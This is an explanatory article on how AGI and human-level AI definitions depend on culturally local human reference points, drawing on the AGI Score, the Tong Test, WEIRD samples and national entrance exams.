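# Culturally specific reference points in defining human-level and transformative AI

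## What it means to compare an AI with a human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Definitions differ, but most measure a machine's progress by comparing it with something human, such as an average adult, a trained professional, a school examination or an episode of economic history. The human side of the comparison is called the reference point. Many common reference points come from one country or a few similar ones, so a verdict such as "human-level" might change if the people or institutions came from somewhere else.

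### AGI, human-level AI and transformative AI

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. "Human-level AI" is a looser term for a system that matches human performance, on one task or on all of them.

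Transformative AI, unlike human-level AI, is defined by its effects on society, whatever the machine is like. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do that without resembling a human mind, and a system that matched people at everything might change little if it cost too much to run. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous about how much change is enough.

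"Human-level" is easy to confuse with "human-like". Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, use "human-like" for thinking by processes comparable to ours and "human-level" for thinking as well as we do, and they point out that neither implies the other. A pocket calculator divides better than any person, but by a process no person would use. A program built to reproduce a tired student's mistakes would be human-like but perform poorly. Burnell and colleagues' framework measures level, since it scores what a system accomplishes regardless of how.

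Researchers disagree about whether performance is enough to establish general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that general intelligence is already here. According to a summary by Johnson, of UC San Diego, they hold that frontier models meet both the Turing-test and expert tiers in a series of increasingly strong evidence, and that many traits of human minds are inessential. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. This disagreement would exist even if every country had the same schools and exams. Local reference points become a problem only when performance counts as evidence and someone has to decide whose performance the machine must match.

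### What a score means

A raw score means little by itself, and it can be interpreted in two ways. The education researcher James Popham explained them with a spelling test in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). A pupil correctly spells 90% of a sample from a list of hard words. A criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list, regardless of how well others spell. A norm-referenced interpretation ranks the pupil against other people, so the same 90% might put the pupil at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the others spell. Popham insisted that the labels apply to the interpretation, not the test, since the same answers can support both interpretations.

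The "others" are the reference population, which the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines as the population of test takers that the norms represent. All 15-year-olds in Brazil could be one such population. In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks that the AI gets. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms, which is a norm-referenced score, so the result depends on who is in the sample.

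The choice of human population can change how a machine's score ranks. Suppose test scores are normally distributed in two populations, with a mean of 50 in population A, a mean of 65 in population B, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. A machine that scores 60 is one standard deviation above the mean in A, at about the 84th percentile, but half a standard deviation below the mean in B, at about the 31st.

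| Machine's score | Percentile in A (mean 50) | Percentile in B (mean 65) | Above the median person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31st | 2nd | In neither |
| 60 | 84th | 31st | In A only |
| 70 | 98th | 69th | In both |
| 95 | above the 99.9th | about the 99.9th | In both |

The machine is the same in both middle columns, and the verdicts conflict only for scores between 50 and 65. If "human-level" means the 90th percentile, the bars rise to about 63 and 78, and the verdicts conflict between those scores instead. Below both bars or above both, the choice of population can change the percentile but not the yes-or-no verdict. A series of models that gains 30 points a year would cross the disputed range in six months. A large difference between populations may therefore lead to only a brief disagreement about machines, or none.

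### Whether the test measures the same thing

The 15-point gap between A and B could have two causes. People in B may be better at whatever the test measures, or the test may be easier for them for an unrelated reason, such as a bad translation in A. To find out which, psychologists check whether the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to.

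*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why human tests suit AI badly, defines invariance formally. A person's score on one question is X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α is a constant that makes the question easier or harder for everyone, and ε is noise. Invariance requires that, once ξ is fixed, the distribution of X does not depend on the group g: F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ). If α is higher in group B than in group A, equally able people from the two groups have different expected scores, and comparing their percentiles is not a reliable way to compare their ability.

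A failure of invariance in a single question is called differential item functioning. For instance, a probability problem about baseball innings may be harder for a pupil who has never watched baseball than for an equally able one who has. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) treats invariance as a condition for comparing averages between groups or countries. A test that fails this condition does not always need to be replaced. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of an intelligence test for children, notes that a failure can be a reason to give subgroups their own norms.

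Invariance can also fail between people and machines, which is a separate problem. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a machine to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The evidence is clearest for personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, by up to 1.5 scale points. The models' answers also lacked the five-factor structure that human answers show.

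That result is hard to extend to ability tests, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it. But a test score may not support the same inferences about an AI's other abilities as it does about a human's. Sühr and colleagues mention the bar exam, which AI systems have taken, and three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. They accept that benchmarks can still rank models against one another. Their objection would apply even in a world with a single culture, so it isn't evidence that reference points are *culturally* local.

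### Who usually stands in for "humans"

Much of what psychologists know about human performance comes from studying a small part of humanity, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). A memory norm based on psychology students in Ohio, for example, is a WEIRD norm. They cited a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, with about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the US. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples included only undergraduates taking psychology courses.

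A narrow sample misleads only if the people it leaves out differ from those it includes. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative experiments on fairness, reasoning, spatial thinking and other topics, and found substantial variation, with WEIRD participants often at one end of the range. Even vision varied, including susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists adjusted the lines until people in different societies saw them as the same length. The illusion was strongest in WEIRD settings and absent among some foragers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Some of these differences may come from how participants understood an unfamiliar experiment rather than from how they think or see.

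Henrich and colleagues expect a full accounting to reveal many similarities among human minds. They consider it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample when there is good evidence that the domain varies little, or when the sample sits near the middle of the human range. The label "non-WEIRD" does not describe a group, and OECS likens it to sorting all animals into penguins and non-penguins.

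According to OECS, over 90% of participants still come from the US, Canada and a few Western European countries, and the humans compared with AI are nearly always WEIRD. Computing research has a similar slant. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites counts in which 73% of papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, focused on Western populations.

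In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which humans people had in mind when they claimed that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance". They also gave an OpenAI model the questions of the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the US, the model's answers were less similar to people's as that distance grew (r = −0.70). This finding concerns similarity, mostly in attitudes, and newer models have long since replaced the one they tested. It does not show that using a different baseline would change any verdict about an AI's level.

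### Content, population and social meaning

An examination can be local in several senses, which need different corrections. It is local in content when it asks for facts that one country teaches, such as the amendments to the US Constitution. A foreign candidate lacks what NCME calls "opportunity to learn", meaning exposure to the tested material and to the language and majority culture behind the test. Local content distorts criterion-referenced interpretations of a score as well as percentiles, since a candidate who knows 60% of an American history syllabus does not necessarily know 60% of a broader history syllabus.

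A reference point can also be based on a local population even when its content is general. An algebra test may contain no national facts, but a percentile on it is relative to the people who took it, perhaps teenagers applying to American colleges. NCME distinguishes proper norms from "user norms", which describe a group that does not represent any well-defined population, such as everyone who took the test in a certain period. Many exam percentiles are based on user norms. Translating the test would not change which people the percentile describes, so a different sample of people would have to be tested.

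The social meaning of a qualification can also differ between countries. NCME defines licensing as legal permission to practise an occupation, usually from a government agency. Two countries could set doctors the same written exam but require different amounts of supervised practice for a licence, and let licensed doctors do different things unsupervised. A machine that passes the exam has met only one of the requirements for a licence, and how much that requirement counts for depends on the country. Changing the exam's questions or norms would not remove this difference.

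### The argument about local reference points

These concepts make it possible to state a worry that runs through much of the criticism of "human-level" claims. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, holds that the comparison class "human" is ill-defined, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, so that "performs at the level of a human" lacks a fixed reference point. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, say that such claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. Put as an argument about countries, it runs:

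1. Definitions of advanced AI rest on local reference points.
2. These reference points are not equivalent across countries.
3. Judgments about AI depend on them, including evaluations, forecasts and capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a company policy or a law requires some action).
4. So those judgments are inconsistent.

The claim that definitions rest on local reference points would be wrong if the definitions in use named no particular people or institutions, or named them only as illustrations. One can test whether a local example is only an illustration by deleting it and checking whether the definition still classifies systems the same way. A definition that listed tasks and required results, without ranking systems against anyone, would rest on local reference points only if the tasks themselves were local.

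Whether human baselines from different countries are equivalent is an empirical question. It would be evidence of equivalence if adults with comparable schooling got similar scores on a test shown to measure the same thing in each country, or if licences in the same profession required the same competence. Results from culture-fair tests, which aim to remove local content, are also relevant. Even if two baselines differ, the difference may be too small to matter, as with a gap of half a point.

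The claim that a judgment depends on the reference point would be wrong if changing the reference point left the judgment the same. This happens whenever a machine's score falls outside the disputed zone, as the scores of 45 and 95 in the table do. It would also happen if forecasters gave the same dates whichever country's workers the question named, or if regulators in practice acted on something else, such as the harm a system could do.

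Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Romero and colleagues recall that the metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Another convention could have been chosen, but the metre gives consistent lengths because everyone uses the same one. Similarly, if evaluators in Lagos, Seoul and Boston all measured machines against American graduates, their verdicts would agree even though their standard was parochial. Verdicts become inconsistent only if people use the same words for different reference points, or treat one country's reference point as if it stood for everyone's. The machine that scored 60 is at the 84th percentile in A and the 31st percentile in B, and these results contradict each other only if one person shortens the first to "above human level" and another shortens the second to "below human level".

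## The person named in definitions of AGI

The best-known definitions of AGI name a kind of person, and a machine qualifies when it matches that person over a wide range of mental tasks. These people include skilled adults, well-educated adults, adults who finished secondary school, typical people and, in a definition from Beijing, small children. The definitions don't specify the person's nationality, so any local content has to come from the tests or from the real people chosen for comparison with the machine.

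### Skilled, well-educated and typical adults

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with skilled adults. It grades systems by how many kinds of task they cover and how well they perform, expressed as a percentile of skilled adults. To reach "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies that level as closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, and notes that the framework put the leading language models one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

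Requiring skill makes the comparison group change from task to task. The group is people who can write English for one task and people who play Go for another, and these people live largely in different places. The skilled adult is therefore a composite of many specialists, whose countries depend on which tasks an evaluator picks.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They say that a perfect score on their test represents mastery of everything it covers, whatever degrees a person holds, although "well-educated" suggests a university graduate. Their definition excludes physical skills, economic usefulness and the combined expertise of all educated people. Many of their tasks are easy for humans, such as recalling the plot of a short story after two days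 of other experiences.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a baseline that nominally requires less education. It is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling, which they equate with finishing high school in the US. They wanted a broad sample of humanity, but they also wanted its members to have the knowledge that real-world situations demand, which adults typically hone through formal education.

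Shane Legg, a co-author of that framework, also uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. This drops the schooling requirement. But the typical adult worldwide has had less schooling than the typical adult in a rich country, and the definition does not specify which one sets the bar.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities to convert the standard of a well-educated adult into a list of tasks. The theory goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one component accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on a typical set of tests.

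The rest of the variation has a pattern too. If many people take a range of short tests, their vocabulary scores will probably correlate strongly with their general information scores and less strongly with their scores on mentally rotating shapes. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden variables that would produce such a pattern. Raymond Cattell used it to separate fluid reasoning, which people apply to unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they learn. John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies and arranged abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as memory span at the bottom. CHC theory combines Cattell and Horn's scheme with Carroll's.

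Hendrycks and colleagues call Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They add that almost all the major tests clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. The nature of *g*, the general factor of intelligence, remains in dispute. Krakauer describes rival explanations in which no single capacity exists: different tests may draw on overlapping mental processes, or abilities may help one another develop. This dispute matters little for the AGI Score, which uses the theory's list of broad abilities and does not need *g*. Whether people everywhere have the same abilities matters more, and that is a question for cross-cultural evidence.

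The structure may also fail to carry over to machines. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that it does so in AI systems, so they give every broad ability the same weight. Krakauer treated 19 language models as test-takers and five benchmarks as tests, and found that one component explained 90% of the variance, far more than in people. Part of that figure reflects differences in release date, because later models are better at almost everything. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, but the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a change in structure.

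The AGI Score assigns 10 points to each of ten abilities, and a score of 100 means AGI. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 | 1 |
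| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Find an area from a diagram | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 | 6 |
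| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Spot the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

### The American and English items

Of the 100 points, 21 have a visible tie to the United States or to the English language. The table shows the number of these points and the two models' scores on them, on the assumption that GPT-4 earned its single point for probability on the easier half of that topic, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as SAT-level.

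| Part of the score | Local tie | Points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, social science and history | Advanced Placement exams | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writing | GRE essay prompts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| English usage | Knowledge of English itself | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Culture | Examples labelled "US-centric" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Algebra, geometry, calculus and half of probability | Difficulty described by American exams and contests | 7 | 2 | 7 |
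| Total | | 21 | 12 | 20 |

Advanced Placement (AP) exams follow university-style courses in American secondary schools and are graded from 1 to 5. Science, social science and history are worth 2 points each, and a system earns both points in an area by showing proficiency in two subjects. A grade of 5 on an AP exam is enough to show proficiency in a subject, though physics takes a 5 on each of two exams. Not all of the content is about the United States. A system can earn both history points through world history and art history, without being tested on US history. Sample questions in those two subjects cover the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes, and one on comparative government concerns Iran's Guardian Council.

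The standard is more local than the content. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a 5 on an AP exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. This percentile is a user norm, since the test-takers are students who chose that course, mostly in the US. However, a 5 is sufficient but not necessary for the point, subject to checks that the system has not memorised the answers. A tester could award the chemistry point based on an Indian or Chinese examination. Without any mention of AP, the science items would still require appreciable knowledge of two sciences, but the history requirement would be vaguer because educated people in Texas and Turkey learn different history.

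The GRE, a graduate school admissions test, plays a similar role for writing. A score of at least 4 out of 6 on its essay prompts is enough for all 3 points, though a tester could also accept other essays.

English usage is different because English is part of what the score measures. The 3 points cover English spelling, punctuation, capitalisation and grammar, and one of the tests, on judging whether English sentences are acceptable, is necessary for a point. A machine with all the abilities of an educated Mandarin speaker who knows no English could score at most 97, and probably far less, since the reading tests are in English too. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their illustrative examples "are specific to the English language and are not culturally agnostic", and suggest adapting them to other languages, but for these 3 points the component itself would have to change. Burnell and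 colleagues avoid the problem because their framework lets a system demonstrate reading comprehension by mastering any one language.

The 2 points for culture are split between current affairs and popular culture. Sample questions ask who the US president is, whether the American economy has been in recession, and which word comes next in a recording of "White Christmas". A tester in Jakarta could replace them with questions about Indonesia, but the two versions would measure different knowledge, and a point might be harder to earn on one than on the other.

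In mathematics, by contrast, the American references only describe how hard the problems should be. Hendrycks and colleagues set the easier algebra and geometry at the level of the SAT, a university admissions test, the harder problems at the level of MathCounts, a school competition, and calculus at the level of AP Calculus. One sample problem, finding the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle, has the same answer in every country, and little in the content of these 7 points is specific to the United States.

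Not all the references are American. The test for deduction, worth 2 points, is LogiQA 2.0, which is adapted from China's civil service examination. One sample question is about who comes from Shanghai and has a master's degree. A Hollywood film does not make an item culturally specific if the system watches the film first, as it does in the working-memory tasks.

### Whether the local items changed the verdict

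GPT-5 earned 20 of the 21 points with a local tie. The one it lost was for culture. Its other 42 missing points came from elsewhere, including all 10 for storing long-term memories. Suppose testers in another country replaced all 21 points with their own items. GPT-5 would score 37 if it failed every replacement and 58 if it passed every one, neither of which is close to 100. GPT-4 would score between 15 and 36, so GPT-5 would still score higher even if it failed every replacement and GPT-4 passed every one.

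The measured rate of progress depends a little more on the local items. The score rose by 30 points between the two models, and 8 of those points came from items with a local tie. But 5 of the 8 were in mathematics, so a tester elsewhere might reasonably dispute only the other 3, which were for English usage and culture.

This reassurance applies to systems far from the threshold. AGI requires 100 points, so a machine with 99 that lacked only American popular culture would not count as AGI, although many well-educated adults outside the US would lose the same point. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total, which would show such a case. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year. Their official website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so GPT-5's score does not settle how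 much the local items matter for current systems.

The choice of people also affects some items that look neutral. All 10 points for speed depend on matching the average well-educated adult, and the 6 for fluency of recall depend on matching a typical one. Another 4, for induction, depend on a percentile on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. On each of two versions, one in pictures and one in words, a system gets 1 point at the 50th percentile or 2 at the 90th. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system with "a human population" but do not say which one. A score near either cut-off could change with the population, as in the example of populations A and B.

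GPT-5 earned 9 of these 20 norm-referenced points. It lost most of the other 11 for speed. It handled images and sound slowly or not at all, so adults from almost any country would probably have beaten it. The 2 points it lost for induction depend more on the choice of norms, but earning both would raise its total only to 59.

### How much schooling the sample has had

Burnell and colleagues propose to give people the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools, so the standard would come from measured performance. The weakness of this baseline is that it calls for a representative sample without naming the country the sample should represent. Participants must also have finished upper secondary school, a requirement that selects different parts of the population in different places.

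To see how much this could matter, suppose as an idealisation that schooling sorts people perfectly by ability. If a share *s* of adults finish upper secondary school, the sample then consists of the most able *s* of all adults, and its median member is at the cutoff for the top *s*/2.

| Share of adults who finish | Sample median, among all adults | Sample's 99th percentile, among all adults |
|---|---|---|
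| 40% | top 20% | top 0.4% |
| 60% | top 30% | top 0.6% |
| 90% | top 45% | top 0.9% |

Suppose ability has the same normal distribution in two countries, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The sample median is about 113 in the country where 40% finish school and about 102 in the country where 90% do. A machine that scores 108 is below the median in the first country and above it in the second, though the two adult populations are identical. The 99th percentiles are closer, at about 140 and 135, because both samples contain nearly all of the most able people.

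In practice, schooling sorts people by ability imperfectly, because money, distance and family duties keep able people out of school, perhaps most of all where few finish. If ability had a correlation of 0.5 with the tendency to stay in school, the average person in the sample would score about 107 in the first country and 101 in the second, roughly half the gap under perfect sorting. With no correlation, there would be no gap. But people also learn in school, and an upper secondary certificate may represent different knowledge in different countries, which could widen the gap or reverse it. Finding the actual difference would require testing people in both countries.

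Pooling countries does not remove the choice. If two countries of equal size have completion rates of 40% and 90%, the second supplies 69% of a pooled sample of people who finished. Evaluators could weight the countries equally or publish percentiles for each.

Using the sample median as the benchmark raises a further problem, whatever the sample's nationality. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten of their faculties, which include perception, learning and social cognition. Few people would do that. About one person in a thousand would if the ten scores were independent, and half would if they were perfectly correlated. Real people fall somewhere in between, so a machine that reaches this mark is more evenly able than the typical member of any national sample.

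### A Chinese definition and a child of six

The most developed alternative from outside the English-speaking world is *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The test is named after the Chinese character for "general". A system qualifies by what it can do in a changing environment with objects and other agents, without reference to a percentile or an educated adult. It must handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, act on values that align with human ones, understand causes, and have a physical or virtual body.

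They reject any fixed number of tasks, arguing that if a hundred are too few to make a system general, so are a hundred and one. They define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ_initial is the set of situations in which the task can begin and φ_target is the set of situations that count as finishing it. For example, tidying a table can start from many messy arrangements and end in many tidy ones. A simulator can generate such tasks without limit.

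The household scenes in *The Tong Test* involve a crying baby, a banknote on the floor beside spilled coffee, and a small child who wants sharp scissors. A good response depends on values as well as skill. Peng and colleagues want systems to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations, but families and societies disagree about children, money and obedience. Whether a system meets their definition can therefore depend on local values, which mostly do not affect the AGI Score.

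*人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, 彭, 何 and colleagues, returns to a human reference point. It aims to determine what age of child a system resembles. This fits the earlier work of the institute, whose model agent is a simulated little girl called TongTong who learns continuously from her surroundings, according to ICLR's abstract of a conference talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*.

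For the human norms, 彭 and colleagues recruited 343 parents of children aged three to six through a Chinese online platform and kept 333 of the responses. The parents rated 124 behaviours from −2 (their child could not do it at all) to 2 (their child could do it fully). Several behaviours have recognisably Chinese descriptions, such as 察言观色 (reading a person's mood from words and expressions) and 眼里有活 (noticing chores that need doing). The group found its results consistent with milestones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In both, for example, three-year-olds join other children's play, and older children become better with patterns and numbers. This is modest evidence that the developmental sequence is not peculiar to China.

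The group then connected four language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen and Doubao, to a virtual child's body in a simulated home, and ran each model ten times on each of eight tasks. Some models scored above 50 out of 100 on packing a suitcase, where they resembled six-year-olds. The models scored around 30 on tasks such as tidying a table and choosing a gift, and lower on building with blocks, doing jigsaws and cleaning a room.

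Two features of the method make the comparison with children hard to interpret. The children's scores came from parents' ratings rather than from doing the simulated tasks, so they are not a human baseline in the usual sense. 彭 and colleagues also removed tasks that machines find easy, such as counting to ten. They reasoned that memory and calculation are machines' strengths and poor indicators of a stage of development, but removing these tasks lowers any "age" assigned to a model. All four models are also now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

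GPT-4, an earlier relative of GPT-4o, earned all 6 of the AGI Score's points for science, social science and history, where a top AP grade is enough, while GPT-4o fell short of a six-year-old at jigsaws. The results differ because the tasks differ, not because one test is American and the other Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, while the Beijing group makes a body essential. Chinese six-year-olds would presumably beat those models at jigsaws by about as much as American ones would. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher quoted in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, recommends treating such tests as useful tools, not definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature.

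### Whether "human-level" is well defined

Majumdar goes further and calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. People vary, and Majumdar argues that even a representative human would be a poor model of generality because people adapt to a narrow environment. They handle conversation easily because they grow up with it, but fail at large sums that are trivial for a computer.

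Majumdar's alternative is to state every ingredient of the claim. An agent A has an average performance

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where τ is a task drawn from a specified distribution, Π is the measure of success and B is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. On this view, "A is an AGI" has no meaning until someone supplies the distribution, the measure, the budget and a pass mark.

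This makes the choices explicit, but someone still has to make them. An evaluator who sets the pass mark at the median American's score, or draws the tasks from AP exams, reintroduces an American reference point. A sociological comparison can also be precise. For example, "taller than the median Dutch man" can be checked with a tape measure and a survey. "Human-level" lacks that precision mainly because its users don't specify the population.

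The formula also helps explain why the local items in the AGI Score had so little effect. If Π always lies between 0 and 1, replacing a share ε of the tasks can change the average by at most ε. For the AGI Score, ε is 0.21, and GPT-5's actual upward margin was even smaller. But a tiny change in the average can still reverse a yes-or-no verdict by moving a system across the pass mark. Majumdar proves a related result, that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status.

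Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a Mexican university, similarly complains that "better than the average human" conceals which humans, which tasks and which conditions are meant. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of human abilities, on a graded scheme of capabilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, so others need to repeat the exercise. Still, the verdict changed with the definition even though the comparison was always with a well-educated adult, which suggests that disagreement about what to measure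 matters more than disagreement about whom to measure against.

Defenders of the human standard reply that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues regard a machine with all human cognitive capabilities as a historic and philosophical milestone. These are good reasons to compare machines with humans, but not to prefer one country's humans, since a farmer in Malawi and a lawyer in Chicago are equally examples of general intelligence. The case for English-language tests and American exams is practical, because many already exist with published standards that evaluators can use immediately.

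If ordinary people are the example, though, a definition that most of them would fail looks wrong. A system that must do anything that any human can do has to equal Einstein at physics and a champion at chess, which no human does. The same objection applies to a perfect AGI Score, which requires mastery in ten areas, and it is strongest for people who do not read English. One reply is that a milestone for machines is not a test of personhood, so setting it above what a farmer can do does not deny that the farmer is intelligent. Another is that many of the consequences people associate with AGI, such as new science or serious danger, would come from abilities that few people have. The second reply is a reason to give that level of ability its own name, but it does not show that "human-level" should mean a level that hardly any human reaches.

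Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its goal. The traps they describe include an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they mean the same thing by it, and the presumption that a definition is value-neutral. They argue that intelligence resembles health in that defining it means deciding which abilities are desirable. They recommend replacing the one general goal with several specific ones and involving a wider range of people in choosing them.

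The point about values applies to the AGI Score even without its American items. Giving reaction speed as much weight as reasoning is a judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. However, a detailed definition helps counter the illusion of consensus. Readers can object to the 3 points for English only because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote them down. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues exempt *Levels of AGI* from this criticism because it openly calls for examining disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

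People who can object to a definition of AGI may still be unable to change it. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's institutional capacity to contest, certify and revise the technological categories it imports. A ministry that adopted the AGI Score could replace the test of English usage with a test of its own language. Its scores would then not be directly comparable with the published ones unless someone established that the two versions were equally hard.

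## School examinations and professional licences as evidence of machine ability

American school exams account for only a few points of the AGI Score. Other researchers have given machines a whole exam, usually one from their own country, and compared the results with those of human candidates. A Japanese institute chose the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, a Shanghai laboratory chose the gaokao (China's university entrance exam), and OpenAI promoted GPT-4 by citing its result on an American bar exam.

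### The appeal of exams and the meaning of a pass

Exams are convenient tests for machines because examiners already write new questions every year and set marking rules, and the candidates supply scores for comparison. According to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 gaokao. Exam results also make sense to readers who have never heard of an AI benchmark. Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project in 2011 with this in mind ("Todai" is the usual short name for the University of Tokyo). Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, described the goal as an objective benchmark to help people consider where AI could replace humans.

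An exam samples a small part of what a candidate can do, and universities infer the rest. A student who can prove a theorem in an exam hall can almost certainly also follow a lecture and notice when a question makes no sense. Examiners don't test such things because nearly every candidate can do them. Todai Robot's developers had to supply some of this background. In world history, its strongest subject, the robot scored 76 on a mock test, 30 points above the average. According to the Government of Japan (2016), Noriko Arai, a professor at the institute, attributed this partly to several thousand examples of common-sense knowledge that the team had fed the robot, such as the fact that people cannot make things happen after they are dead.

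The conditions of the test also differ. People sit most exams without books, whereas a language model has absorbed an enormous amount of text in training. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that GPT-4 can in effect take the bar exam "open-book", which probably raises its score relative to human candidates. In *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), a reporter for the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News wrote that a student's 700 marks in the gaokao reflect twelve years of study and composure under pressure, unlike a machine's 700. Employers who hire on exam results presumably want some of that persistence as well as the knowledge.

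### Entrance exams in Japan, China and India

The Todai Robot project aimed for a high score on Japan's National Center Test by 2016 and admission to the University of Tokyo in 2021, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013). Its developers reported many results as deviation values, the scale that Japanese schools use to predict a student's chances of admission. The deviation value of a score x is 50 + 10(x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, so it is a norm-referenced score.

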